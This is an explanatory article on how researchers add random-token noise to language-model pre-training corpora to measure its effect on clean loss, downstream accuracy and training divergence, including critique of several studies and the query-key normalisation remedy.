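# Corrupting pre-training data to test how well language models tolerate noise

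## What it means to corrupt a training corpus

A large language model acquires most of its abilities in pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training, when it learns to predict how passages continue in an enormous body of text (the corpus). Most of that text comes from the web, and some of it is junk, such as pages that a crawler decoded with the wrong character set. To measure how much junk harms a model, researchers take a fairly clean corpus and deliberately damage a known share of it, called the noise rate. They then train a model from scratch on the damaged corpus and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the undamaged text.

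Such experiments are needed because web text can't be cleaned completely. According to Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, automatic filters can mistake rare but useful documents for low-quality text, and exhaustive cleaning takes too much computation at the scale of the web. New junk also keeps arriving. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trace it to decoding errors, websites' defences against crawlers, and unmaintained sites.

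Someone who trains on a web crawl doesn't know which of the passages that got through the filters are noise or how many there are, and has no copy of the same crawl without them to compare against. Researchers who add noise themselves know exactly what they added and can compare against the corpus without it. But the added noise may not resemble the noise found in real crawls, and a model that tolerates random tokens might still be harmed by spam pages.

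### Tokens, predictions and nats

Language models process text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model whose design many of these experiments reuse, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), one in ten gives 2.30, and one in a thousand gives 6.91. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all tokens, called the cross-entropy loss. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy loss. A loss of 2.87 nats is a perplexity of about 18,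 roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 18 equally likely tokens.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of a large GPT-2 trained on clean text at 128 positions. The original tokens had an average loss of 4.0 nats, equivalent to a probability of about one in 55. Random tokens at matched positions had an average loss of 17.4 nats, or about one in 36 million.

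Researchers measure the damage on clean held-out text, meaning undamaged text that the model never saw in training. Loss on the training data would mislead them, because noise raises it even when the model has learned English perfectly well. Ru and colleagues prove the relevant identity for noise that never overlaps with real text. If a share α of the corpus is noise, then

loss on the mixed corpus = α × loss on the noise + (1 − α) × loss on the clean text.

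Suppose a model's loss is 2.9 nats on ordinary text and 10.8 on random tokens, the lowest loss any model can achieve on them. If 20% of the tokens are random, its loss on the mixture is 0.2 × 10.8 + 0.8 × 2.9, or about 4.5 nats. This is more than 50% higher than its loss on ordinary text alone, even though the model is no worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Five ways to damage a sentence

Take a sentence of ten words and pretend that each word is one token.

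| Operation | Result | Share of tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | The ferry leaves the old harbour at nine every morning | 0% |
| Whole sequence replaced | gram violet 417 Senate ously pipe hence DX orchard un | 100% |
| Two tokens inserted | The ferry violet leaves the old harbour at 417 nine every morning | 17% |
| Two tokens overwritten | The ferry violet the old harbour at 417 every morning | 20% |
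| A window of four permuted | The ferry leaves at harbour the old nine every morning | 40% |
| A span of four overwritten | The ferry leaves gram ously pipe DX nine every morning | 40% |

Sample-level corruption replaces the whole sequence. Token-level corruption inserts, overwrites or reorders individual tokens, and span-level corruption overwrites a run of neighbouring tokens. Sequences in real experiments are much longer than ten tokens; Guo and colleagues use sequences of 2,048. For sample-level noise, each training sequence has a set probability of being replaced by tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. To reorder tokens, they split the sequence into 64 windows of 32 tokens, pick windows at random until these cover the target share, and shuffle the tokens inside each one. For span-level noise, they draw spans with random starting points and lengths between 5 and 20 tokens until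 these cover the target share, then overwrite them with random tokens.

These operations destroy different information. Insertion keeps all the original tokens in order but spaces them further apart. Overwriting removes the original tokens. Permutation keeps all the words but loses their order, so a reader of the damaged ferry sentence can still tell that it is about a ferry and a harbour. A fully random sequence is recognisable as noise within a few tokens, whereas the text before a single random token in a good sentence gives no sign that it is coming.

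### Why random tokens have a floor

No model can learn to predict uniform random tokens, however large it is or however long it trains, and the limit is easy to calculate. Let the vocabulary have V tokens and let the model assign probability q₁ to the first, q₂ to the second, and so on, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. Each token turns up with probability 1/V whatever came before, so the expected loss is the average of −ln qᵢ over the vocabulary. Rewrite that as

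ln V − average of ln(V·qᵢ).

Since ln x is never more than x − 1, the average of ln(V·qᵢ) is never more than the average of V·qᵢ − 1, which is zero. The expected loss is therefore at least ln V, and it equals ln V only when the model gives every token the same probability. For GPT-2's vocabulary, ln(50,257) is about 10.82 nats. (Ru and colleagues put the vocabulary at 50,256, which makes no visible difference.)

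This is a special case of a general limit. Any source of text has an entropy rate, the average unpredictability per token that remains even to someone who knows exactly how the source works, and no model's expected loss on fresh text from that source can fall below it. Training loss can fall below it when a model sees the same text repeatedly. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) trained models on many passes over a small artificial corpus with a known entropy rate. Training loss fell far below that rate in every run because the models had memorised the particular sequences. Models can memorise recurring noise in the same way, which is one more reason to distrust training loss.

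In Yuan and colleagues' test, a GPT-2 trained on clean text had a loss of 17.4 nats on random tokens, far worse than the 10.8 nats it would have had by giving every token equal probability. Its loss was higher because it gave high probability to real words. Training on noise can teach a model to spread its probability more evenly, which brings the loss down towards 10.8, but the model can learn nothing more from the noise.

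The floor depends on the noise vocabulary, the set of tokens from which the experimenter draws. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) use a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, so uniform noise over the full vocabulary has a floor of 12.2 nats. In some experiments they draw noise from only five tokens, reasoning that real junk such as hash codes uses few distinct symbols. The floor is then ln 5, about 1.6 nats, which is lower than GPT-2's loss on ordinary English. The two kinds of noise are very different training material, even though both are "uniform random".

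### What "30% noise" can mean

Noise rates from different papers often aren't comparable. The biggest difference is in what happens to the clean text. Guo and colleagues keep the batch size, sequence length and number of training steps fixed. Their smaller model, with 160 million parameters, trains on about 655 million tokens. At a 30% noise rate, roughly 197 million of those are random, which leaves 459 million tokens of real text. Because of this loss of clean text, or displacement, the model would probably end up somewhat worse even if the noise itself did no harm. A third model, trained only on the 459 million clean tokens, would help separate the effect of displacement from the harm done by the noise itself.

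In their main experiments in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) instead hold the amount of clean data constant and train for longer to make room for the noise. The noise therefore doesn't displace clean data, but noisier runs get more computation. Their ratio r compares the noise with the clean data, so the noise rate in the usual sense is r/(1 + r). A ratio of 0.3 means 23% noise, and a ratio of 1 means 50%. Ru and colleagues combine the two designs by appending noise to an intact corpus but training for a fixed number of steps, so the noise still uses up part of the training budget.

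Inserting noise can also displace text, though less visibly. To reach a noise rate of α in a document of n tokens, Zhang and colleagues insert nα/(1 − α) noise tokens. At 20% noise, a 100-token document gains 25 noise tokens and grows to 125. All the original tokens remain, but because the documents are longer, a fixed number of training steps covers fewer of them.

Studies also differ in whether the corruption percentage refers to tokens or samples. Zhang and colleagues count tokens. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) count samples, and they replace only half of the tokens in each corrupted sample of ordinary text with random ones. A corpus with 25% of its samples corrupted therefore has about 12.5% of its tokens corrupted. However, they illustrate their formal definition of the corruption rate with an example based on tokens. The two percentages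 are the same when random tokens fill whole sequences of equal length.

Experimenters can also choose whether to corrupt the targets a model must predict, the inputs it predicts from, or both. Yuan and colleagues point out that every token plays both roles in training. In "The ferry violet the old harbour", the model first has to predict "violet" from "The ferry", and then has to use "violet" as part of the context for predicting "the". Ordinary training on damaged text therefore corrupts both targets and inputs. Peng and Jin corrupt only the targets, while Shin and Kim corrupt only the inputs. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also tests input-only corruption as a guard against overfitting to repeated data.

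This choice affects how to interpret a rise in loss. Suppose random tokens replace a share e of the targets, at positions the model can't predict. The model then minimises its training loss by keeping 1 − e of its probability on sensible continuations and spreading the rest over the whole vocabulary. On clean text, this hedging adds at most −ln(1 − e) nats to the loss, which is 0.11 at 10% noise and 0.69 at 50%. In Peng and Jin's experiment, 50% noise raised GPT-2's loss on clean test text by 0.72, from 2.87 to 3.59. Hedging alone could therefore account for nearly all of the increase, though this doesn't prove that the model learned English as well as the one trained on clean data. Fully random sequences require much less hedging, because the model can recognise them early and predict normally everywhere else.

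### Four things called robustness

Most of these papers conclude that language models are or are not robust to noise, but they do not all use "robust" to mean the same property. A model can have one kind of robustness without the others.

Claims that a model tolerates noise are usually about clean validation loss, the average loss on undamaged held-out text, which Guo and colleagues use as their main measure. How large a rise in this loss still counts as tolerance is a matter of judgment. Peng and Jin describe GPT-2 as remarkably resilient because its loss rose from 2.87 to 3.59 nats when half the targets in the corpus were random. That seems fair for so much noise, but the same rise doubles the model's perplexity, from about 18 to about 36.

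Zhang and colleagues instead measure how often training diverges, meaning that the loss climbs and does not recover. They count a run as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 nats per token above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps. Because runs with identical settings can differ in whether they diverge depending on the random seed, they repeat each experiment with 20 seeds and report the share that diverges. Clean loss can't replace this measure, because an average over the runs that finished would hide the ones that failed, and rescuing a failing run changes the experiment. For example, at 50% noise, Peng and Jin's training would not converge until they made the batches twelve times larger.

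Users care more about what the finished model knows and can do than about its loss, which is a decent but incomplete guide to those things. Ru and colleagues found that a model trained with bell-curve noise, in which token numbers cluster around one value, had a lower clean loss than one trained with near-uniform noise but was about 1.5% less accurate on downstream tasks. Low-quality data may harm stored facts even more. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which such data cut the amount of knowledge a model could hold by as much as a factor of 20.

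Robustness can also mean a finished model's tolerance of damaged prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of sensitivity to wording, found that typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several points even in the largest models it covered. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) compares six kinds of damage to a model's input, including keyboard typos, random token substitution and token shuffling. These operations look just like the ones in the table above, but they are applied to the prompt rather than the training corpus. A model trained on clean text may do worse when a question is misspelled, and a low clean loss after noisy training is not evidence that a model tolerates damaged prompts.

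## Whole sequences of random tokens in GPT-2's training data

A simple way to damage a corpus is to append random tokens without changing its documents. Ru and colleagues did this with OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training corpus. It holds about 8 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Its makers had already filtered out duplicates, non-English pages and poor writing, and Ru and colleagues treated it as free of noise. They trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on the original corpus and on versions in which noise made up 1%, 5% and 20% of the tokens. The 20% version adds about 2 billion random tokens to the 8 billion real ones.

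To design the noise, they collected a few gibberish websites and opened some ordinary ones with the wrong character decoding. Several tokens were very common in the resulting text, so the researchers drew tokens uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary but made about 100 of them more frequent. This roughly copies how often tokens occur in garbled pages but not their order, which is far from random. When a crawler decodes a Russian page with the wrong character set, for example, each Russian letter usually turns into the same few wrong symbols every time. The page becomes a simple cipher that a model could partly learn to predict, whereas all it can learn from the artificial noise is the token frequencies.

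The noise was in one block at the end of the corpus, but the models didn't train on it last. The training code builds on nanoGPT, a small public program that by default picks training sequences from random positions in the corpus. Each sequence was 1,024 tokens long, so nearly every one was either all real text or all noise, which makes this sample-level corruption.

### The rise in clean loss

The noise only slightly worsened predictions on clean text. With 5% noise, the loss on held-out OpenWebText was about 0.2% higher than without noise, and with 20% it was about 1% higher. Longer training kept lowering the loss, and no run collapsed. However, Zhang and colleagues later found that random tokens inside documents can make training collapse.

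Ru and colleagues call the effect disproportionately small, but there is no reason to expect the percentage rise in loss to match the percentage of noise. For a model with a loss of about 2.9 nats, a 20% rise would be 0.58 nats, which would raise perplexity by almost 80%. The actual 1% rise is about 0.03 nats, which raises perplexity by 3%. At 5% noise, the loss rises by about 0.006 nats.

A difference that small could be chance. Ru and colleagues trained five models of this size, one for each noise condition, so they couldn't measure how much the loss varies between identical runs. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, worried that chance might also explain an improvement in a small GPT-2-style model. The model's loss had fallen from 3.692 to 3.678 with gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, and Thomas trained seven more models to see how much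 such runs vary. The drop of 0.014 nats is more than twice the difference that Ru and colleagues attribute to 5% noise.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because 5% noise also raised the loss of two other models, a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and BERT, which learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one.

| Model | Training steps | Loss without noise | Loss with 5% noise |
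|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 10,000 | 3.04 | 3.06 |
| | 50,000 | 2.89 | 2.92 |
| | 100,000 | 2.82 | 2.83 |
| BERT-base | 1 million | 3.21 | 3.23 |
| | 5 million | 2.94 | 2.97 |
| | 10 million | 2.76 | 2.79 |

At the last checkpoint, the gap was about 0.4% for the larger GPT-2 and 1.1% for BERT. Both gaps are still small, but the gap is evidently not always 0.2%.

### What the noise displaced

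Each of the 124-million-parameter models trained for 300,000 steps, or about 197 billion tokens, so noise took the place of real text, and the model with 20% noise trained on only about 157 billion tokens of real text. Because the corpus has only 8 billion tokens, the clean model went through it about 25 times and the noisy one about 20. The noise therefore replaced only repeated passes over the same text, which probably teach a model much less than new text does. In a run that makes a single pass through its corpus, noise would replace text the model had never seen, and 20% noise might well do more harm.

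Ru and colleagues also compared the models after equal amounts of training on clean text. By step 300,000, a model trained with 20% noise has had about 240,000 steps' worth of real text, so they compared it with the clean model at step 240,000. The gap was even smaller in this comparison.

The comparison favours the noisy model, though. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls gradually from 0.0006 to 0.00006 during training, and a model's loss usually drops as the rate comes down. If the decline lasts the whole run, the clean model's rate at step 240,000 is still about 0.00011, nearly twice the final value that the noisy model has reached. A fairer comparison would use a separate clean run whose schedule ends at step 240,000.

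### Why separate noise is cheap

This kind of noise would barely raise an ideal model's loss on real text. If a share α of the training sequences are noise, the best possible model of the mixture gives any sequence of real text at least 1 − α times the probability that a perfect model of clean text would give it. Its total loss on that sequence is therefore at most −ln(1 − α) higher. For 20% noise, this is 0.22 nats, or about 0.0002 nats per token in a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

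Nearly all of this extra loss for the ideal model comes in the first few tokens. If the random tokens were instead scattered through real text, allowing for them could raise the model's loss by up to 0.22 nats at every token, a thousand times as much.

The observed rise of 0.03 nats is more than 100 times the rise for an ideal model, so uncertainty about whether a sequence is noise explains almost none of it. The rest must come from the limits of a real model and a finite training run, such as the text that noise displaced and the updates made on noise. The experiment doesn't separate these causes, but the model can't have memorised all the noise. Even the 5% corpus has about 420 million random tokens, which would take about 6.6 billion bits to record, and the model's parameters hold 4 billion bits at 32 bits each. Ru and colleagues also found that the 5% model's loss on its own training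 noise fell very slowly.

### Proposition 1

Ru and colleagues offer a different explanation. They describe the damaged corpus as a mixture:

P_m = αP_n + (1 − α)P_c

P_c is the distribution of clean text, P_n is the distribution of noise, and P_m is the mixture of the two that the model trains on. Each is a distribution over pairs of a prefix (the text so far) and the next token. Statisticians call this kind of mixture the Huber contamination model.

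One model has trained only on clean text, and another has trained on the mixture. The first model's loss is −ln p_c on clean text and −ln p_n on noise, where p_c and p_n are the typical probabilities it gives to the correct token. The second model has given up some accuracy on clean text to predict noise better, so its losses are −ln(p_c − ε) on clean text and −ln(p_n + ε/k) on noise. Here ε is the probability it has given up on clean text, and k is the number of units it gives up there for each unit it gains on noise.

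Proposition 1 gives the condition under which this trade lowers the training loss. It never does so if

α ≤ k·p_n / (p_c + k·p_n).

The proof is short. The trade changes the loss on the mixture by

−(1 − α) ln(1 − ε/p_c) − α ln(1 + ε/(k·p_n)).

The first term is what the model loses on clean text and the second is what it gains on noise. Because ln(1 + x) is never more than x, the change is at least ε[(1 − α)/p_c − α/(k·p_n)]. That is zero or positive whenever α is at or below the threshold, so the model does best to ignore the noise. Above the threshold some sacrifice pays, and the derivative in the proof shows that the best amount is

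η = αp_c − (1 − α)k·p_n.

The proposition itself gives looser limits. For example, when α is under one third and k is large enough, a model that gives up 3η or more does worse than one that gives up nothing.

The threshold depends heavily on p_n. With a clean loss of 2.9 nats (p_c of about 0.055) and k = 1,000, the threshold is about 25% if the clean model's loss on noise is 10.9 nats, just above the floor for uniform tokens, so 20% noise should do no harm. The threshold drops to 0.05% if that loss is 17.4 nats, as Yuan and colleagues measured for random tokens in real text.

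Ru and colleagues argue that noise does little damage because k is much greater than 1, but k·p_n also has to be large enough relative to p_c. To check the theory against their experiment, they took p_n from a model that had already trained on the mixture for 10,000 steps, although the proposition defines it by a model trained on clean text. Their model had probably learned to spread its predictions widely on noise, which would make the threshold look much higher. Also, k is not a constant that can be known in advance. They calculate it from finished models, and their lower bound for it includes the rise in clean loss, which is what they want to explain.

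Ru and colleagues extend the theory to multilingual models by treating a second language, such as French, as noise for a model of English. If the model predicts both languages about equally well, p_c and p_n are nearly equal, and training on an equal mix of the two should barely harm performance in either. But p_n is supposed to describe a model trained only on English, which would predict French badly. Multilingual models do work well, but Ru and colleagues assume much of what they should explain.

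### Where noise and real text overlap

Ru and colleagues assume that clean text and noise never overlap, so that no prefix from one can occur in the other. This is nearly true for whole random sequences. The assumption fails for the first prediction or two, because any token can start either kind of sequence. But there are about 127 trillion possible runs of three tokens, and a corpus of 8 billion tokens can contain at most 8 billion of them, so fewer than one in 15,000 random triples occurs in it.

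For noise inside real documents, the assumption is false, because ordinary English can precede a random token. The algebra of Proposition 1 still holds, but the reassuring conclusion does not. The algebra holds because the loss on a mixture is always the weighted average of the losses on its parts, even when they overlap. To see why the conclusion fails, suppose the model moves a small share e of its probability from sensible continuations to the whole vocabulary of V tokens. The typical probability of a correct clean token falls by e·p_c, and that of a random token rises by about e/V. The ratio of this fall to this rise, k, is therefore V·p_c, or about 2,800, far above 1. With a loss of 17.4 nats on random tokens, however, k·p_n is only about 0.00008. The best reduction in p_c, η, is then almost exactly αp_c, and the clean loss rises by about −ln(1 − α), the full increase from hedging, which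 is 0.22 nats at 20% noise.

### Uniform against Gaussian noise

According to Proposition 1, noise that is easier to predict should do less harm, because p_n is higher. Ru and colleagues tested this with 5% Gaussian noise, in which token numbers follow a bell curve with a mean of 25,128 and a standard deviation of 500, so about 95% of the noise comes from some 2,000 tokens. The lowest loss a model can achieve on this noise is about 7.6 nats, compared with 10.8 for uniform noise. The sequences are still meaningless, because tokens with neighbouring numbers are mostly unrelated.

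The loss on Gaussian noise was lower, as expected. The model trained on it also had a lower loss on clean text than the model trained on 5% uniform noise, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory only modestly, since there was one run of each kind. There is also no obvious reason why a model trained only on clean text would assign higher probability to those 2,000 tokens. The Gaussian noise is easier to predict mainly for a model that has trained on it, but p_n describes a model that hasn't.

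Predictable noise inside real documents can do more harm than random noise. Yuan and colleagues compared random replacements with more predictable ones. A clean GPT-2 had an average loss of 17.4 nats on the random replacements and 6.6 on the predictable ones. The predictable ones did less damage when the model only had to predict them, but more when it only had to use them as context, perhaps because a plausible wrong word is harder to ignore than an absurd one. This reversal appeared in all three repeats for each of two 1.7-billion-parameter models. Whole sequences of noise avoid the problem because no real text follows the noise within the sequence.

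### Accuracy on classification tasks

To see what the models were useful for, Ru and colleagues froze each one and trained a small classifier on its features, the numbers with which the model represents a text internally. Two of the tasks used film reviews, which the classifier had to mark as positive or negative or grade on a five-point scale. The others were to identify the newsgroup a post came from and to judge customer reviews. They tried a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted features, and a two-layer network, which can combine them in more complicated ways. These are the average accuracies they report:

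| Noise in pre-training | Linear classifier (%) | Two-layer classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.16 | 71.02 |
| 1% uniform | 71.28 | 71.55 |
| 5% uniform | 71.13 | 70.93 |
| 20% uniform | 71.26 | 71.26 |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.78 | 71.08 |

(The individual scores for 20% noise average 71.21 and 71.46, so the reported averages are slightly off.)

Uniform noise had no visible effect on accuracy, even at 20%. Only the combination of Gaussian noise and a linear classifier produced the drop of about 1.5% that Ru and colleagues stress and that motivates the second half of their paper. More than half of that drop comes from the five-point film grades, where accuracy fell from 49.19% to 46.15%, while accuracy on newsgroups rose slightly. With the two-layer classifier, the model trained with Gaussian noise did as well as the clean one. Its features apparently still contained the useful information,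 but a linear classifier could make less use of it.

The Gaussian model thus had a lower clean loss but slightly worse features for one purpose. Liu, Xie and colleagues had already shown in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023) that models with equal pre-training loss can perform differently on later tasks, depending on how they were trained. One of their examples is a hypothetical look-up table that gives exactly the right probability for every next token but still does worse on later tasks than an ordinarily trained model.

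The uniform-noise result is also narrow, because all four tasks involve identifying the topic or sentiment of a text. None tests whether 20% noise made the model worse at recalling facts or writing.

### Local Gradient Matching

Ru and colleagues propose a remedy that changes only the classifier and doesn't need access to the language model's parameters. For each text, they take the model's features and make a copy with a little random noise added. They then compute the classifier's gradient, which gives the direction in which training would adjust its weights, once on the original features and once on the copies. The size of the difference between the two average gradients is the Local Gradient Matching loss, L_gm. The classifier trains on

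L = L_ce + λ·L_gm,

where L_ce is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the weight of the new term (0.15 for the GPT-2 models). The idea is that a classifier whose gradients barely change when its inputs do will also cope with whatever disturbance noisy pre-training left in the features.

The method raised the Gaussian model's linear accuracy from 69.78% to 70.67%, still below the clean model's original 71.16%. But it also raised the clean model's accuracy to 71.85%, while the model with 20% uniform noise gained less, reaching 71.42%. Ru and colleagues also applied it to published models to which they had added no noise. For Meta's Llama-3-8B, average accuracy on four other language tasks rose from 75.51% to 77.10% with a linear classifier and from 72.42% to 75.33% with a two-layer one. They present these gains as a sign that the method is versatile. They also suggest that it is a general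 way to train better classifiers on fixed features, with no special connection to noise in pre-training.

### Better predictions on arXiv and Wikipedia

When Ru and colleagues measured the models' loss on text from Wikipedia and from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, the models trained with uniform noise did better than the clean model, which goes against all the other results. Results for the Gaussian model differed between the two sources. Ru and colleagues suggest that random noise may make models more robust, and point to earlier work in which pure-noise images helped train image classifiers.

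The noise may have made the models less confident. Scientific papers contain many symbols and formulas that are rare in OpenWebText, and a model that gives unlikely tokens a little more probability avoids some very large losses on them. The clean model may also have overfitted to OpenWebText after 25 passes over it. Or the differences may be due to chance, since there was only one run at each noise level. Repeated runs would show whether the differences are due to chance. Breaking the loss down by token would help test whether they come from lower confidence, which should help mainly on rare tokens.

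## Random tokens inserted into documents, and training that collapses

When a large model is being trained, its loss sometimes falls for thousands of steps, then climbs and never recovers. Engineers then have to restart from a saved copy of the model, perhaps with a lower learning rate or without the data that came just before the failure. They often suspect noisy data, but they can't tell from a failed run on a web crawl whether noise was the cause. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding random tokens to clean documents and counting how many runs diverged. Their models had between 480 million and 5.2 billion parameters. Many of the runs diverged, unlike the GPT-2 runs in which the noise came in separate sequences.

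### Inserting and overwriting tokens

The noise rate α is the share of tokens in the final document that are noise. Adding k random tokens to a document of n tokens gives α = k/(n + k), so a noise rate of α requires k = nα/(1 − α) random tokens. A 1,000-token document therefore gains about 53 noise tokens at 5% noise, 1,222 at 55% and 2,333 at 70%, where it is more than three times its original length.

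When tokens are overwritten instead, each token has probability α of being replaced by a random one. At α = 55%, a 1,000-token document stays the same length but loses about 550 of its original tokens.

Either way, about 45% of the tokens the model trains on are real, or about 3,700 in each 8,192-token training sequence. With insertion, these tokens form a complete passage, which a reader could recover by crossing out the noise. With overwriting, they are what remains of a passage more than twice as long.

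The noise comes either from the tokenizer's full vocabulary of 200,000 tokens or from a much smaller set, which in some experiments has only five tokens. The small sets imitate junk such as hash codes, the random-looking strings that software computes from files to identify them. A hash code usually contains only the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so its tokens come from a small part of the vocabulary, though their order is unpredictable.

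Five tokens is an extreme version of this, because a tokenizer can combine those 16 characters into hundreds of different tokens, such as pairs and triples of digits. A hash code on a web page is also an unbroken run of many tokens, whereas noise scattered at random through a document comes in runs averaging only about two tokens, even at a 55% noise rate.

### What made training diverge

All of Zhang and colleagues' clean runs were stable, so the learning rate and architecture did not cause the failures on their own. They counted a run as diverged only if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its earlier minimum for 600 steps. This fairly strict standard excludes spikes that recover within 600 steps and runs that start to fail just before training ends.

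At the same noise rate, noise drawn from fewer distinct tokens caused more divergences. The choice of tokens hardly mattered, so the damage seems to depend on how many different tokens the noise contains and not on what they mean. The noise that caused more divergences was also more predictable, since the lowest possible loss is 1.6 nats per token on five-token noise and 12.2 on noise from the full vocabulary. In Ru and colleagues' theory, predictable noise does less harm, but the theory concerns the clean loss of the best possible model and does not cover whether training reaches that model.

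Inserting random tokens caused training to diverge more often than overwriting tokens did, even though insertion keeps all the original words.

Whether training diverged depended heavily on the noise rate. With a 10-layer model of 540 million parameters, none of the 20 runs diverged at 30% noise, all of them diverged at 70%, and some diverged at rates in between.

Larger models also diverged more often. To find out whether depth or width was responsible, Zhang and colleagues trained three series of models:

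| What they varied | Width | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 2,048 | 5 to 35 | 1.1 to 2.5 billion |
| Width | 1,024 to 4,096 | 10 | 540 million to 3.4 billion |
| Both | 1,024 to 4,096 | 5 to 20 | 480 million to 5.2 billion |

Depth affected training stability more than width did. The 35-layer model diverged in 15% of its runs at only 5% noise, although it has fewer parameters than the widest 10-layer model.

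That 15% is three runs out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 38%. If noise had no effect and three of the 40 runs were going to fail anyway, all three would be among the 20 noisy runs about one time in nine. The trend across models and noise rates is therefore better evidence than this one figure.

Part of the depth effect may come from the learning rate. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (Wortsman, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that adding layers makes a model sensitive to its learning rate faster than adding width does. Engineers often tune the learning rate on a small model and carry it over to larger ones with a method called µP, whose theory covers only changes in width. *Don't be lazy* (2025) found that under µP the best learning rate changes as a model gets deeper. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) found a similar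 problem in image models. µP worked well for models about as deep as the one used for tuning, but a much deeper model learned poorly, apparently because its weight updates were too large. A learning rate that suits 10 layers could therefore be too high for 35, making the deeper model less tolerant of noise.

### Attention logits as a warning sign

A model can fail in several ways, and Zhang and colleagues wanted to tell failures due to noise from failures due to an excessive learning rate. They looked mainly at attention, the part of the model that brings in information from earlier tokens. For the current token the model computes a vector called a query, q, and for each token it can look back at, a vector called a key, k. The attention logit for a pair is

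z = q·k / √d,

where d is the length of the list of numbers in each vector, 128 in these models. The softmax function then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The weights set how much each token contributes.

Attention weights depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the weight, and one whose logit is 10 higher gets about 22,000 times as much. When logits run into the thousands, a single token usually takes nearly all the attention. A small change in the parameters then either has no effect or abruptly switches the attention to a different token, so training provides little useful information about how to improve the model.

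Wortsman and colleagues provoked this failure in small models by raising the learning rate. Every model whose largest logit was above about 10,000 at step 2,000 later diverged. They predicted from the trend in smaller models that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would exceed that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01, and when they trained it, it diverged. They also raised the logits of a 10-million-parameter model to chosen values. The loss began to worsen at around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

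In Zhang and colleagues' own high-learning-rate runs, the threshold was about 4,000. They had expected it to be below 10,000 because their runs were shorter and they measured the logits earlier. In the noisy runs, the largest logits never passed 4,000, even at noise rates where every run diverged. Divergences began to appear in configurations whose largest logits exceeded about 1,800. The same two thresholds held for three ordinary models, with 540 million, 1.5 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and for a mixture-of-experts model.

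They propose using the thresholds for diagnosis. If a run diverges after its largest logit has passed 1,800 but not 4,000, noise is a more likely cause than a high learning rate. These numbers probably won't transfer to other training set-ups, since the threshold for the same high-learning-rate failure was 10,000 in one study and 4,000 in the other. A team would have to find its own thresholds by making small models diverge, some from noise and some from high learning rates. Some runs that pass 1,800 also finish normally. And the test doesn't account for combined causes, whereas a real run might fail because its learning rate was a little too high for data that was a little too noisy.

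Among configurations that diverged about equally often, the noisy ones had smaller parameters overall. Raising the learning rate made the parameters larger, but raising the noise rate did not. Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise and high learning rates cause divergence through distinct mechanisms. The measurements do distinguish the two failures, but in both cases the logits grow because the queries and keys get longer, not because their directions become better aligned. The same remedy also works for both.

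### Normalising queries and keys

The remedy, query-key normalisation, rescales every query and key to a standard length before the model multiplies them. The product of two vectors is

q·k = |q| |k| cos θ,

where |q| and |k| are their lengths and θ is the angle between them. After normalisation each length is √d, so the logit can't exceed √d × √d / √d = √d. With d = 128, that is about 11. The model also learns some scaling factors that can raise this limit, but they are the same for all tokens, so it can no longer make one particular token's key much longer than the rest.

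With normalisation, no run of the 540-million-parameter model diverged, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had diverged without it. Training loss was also slightly lower than in the runs without normalisation that had not diverged.

Clean data was still better, since the loss on real tokens rose with the noise rate even in the unnormalised runs that remained stable. Some of that rise was unavoidable. A model can't predict where noise will appear, so it has to reserve some probability for it at every position, which adds about 0.43 nats to its loss on real tokens at 35% noise and 0.80 at 55%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend cleaning the data first and using normalisation where that isn't possible.

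Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, argue that normalisation also discards useful information in the lengths of queries and keys. A longer query concentrates attention on fewer tokens, and a longer key makes its token stand out to many queries. When they shuffled key lengths among tokens in an unnormalised 190-million-parameter model, its loss rose by 0.188 nats, so the model had been relying on those lengths. The same shuffle had almost no effect on a normalised model.

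In practice, normalisation seems to do little harm. Tao and colleagues compared the two designs at five sizes. The normalised model's validation loss was lower at the two smallest sizes, the same at the next two, and 0.01 nats higher at 7 billion parameters.

However, normalisation did not make a finished model more tolerant of damaged input. Replacing 5% of the words in a test text with "AAA" raised perplexity by 56% for the unnormalised 190-million-parameter model and by 59% for the normalised one. Here too, robustness to noise in training is distinct from robustness to noise in a prompt.

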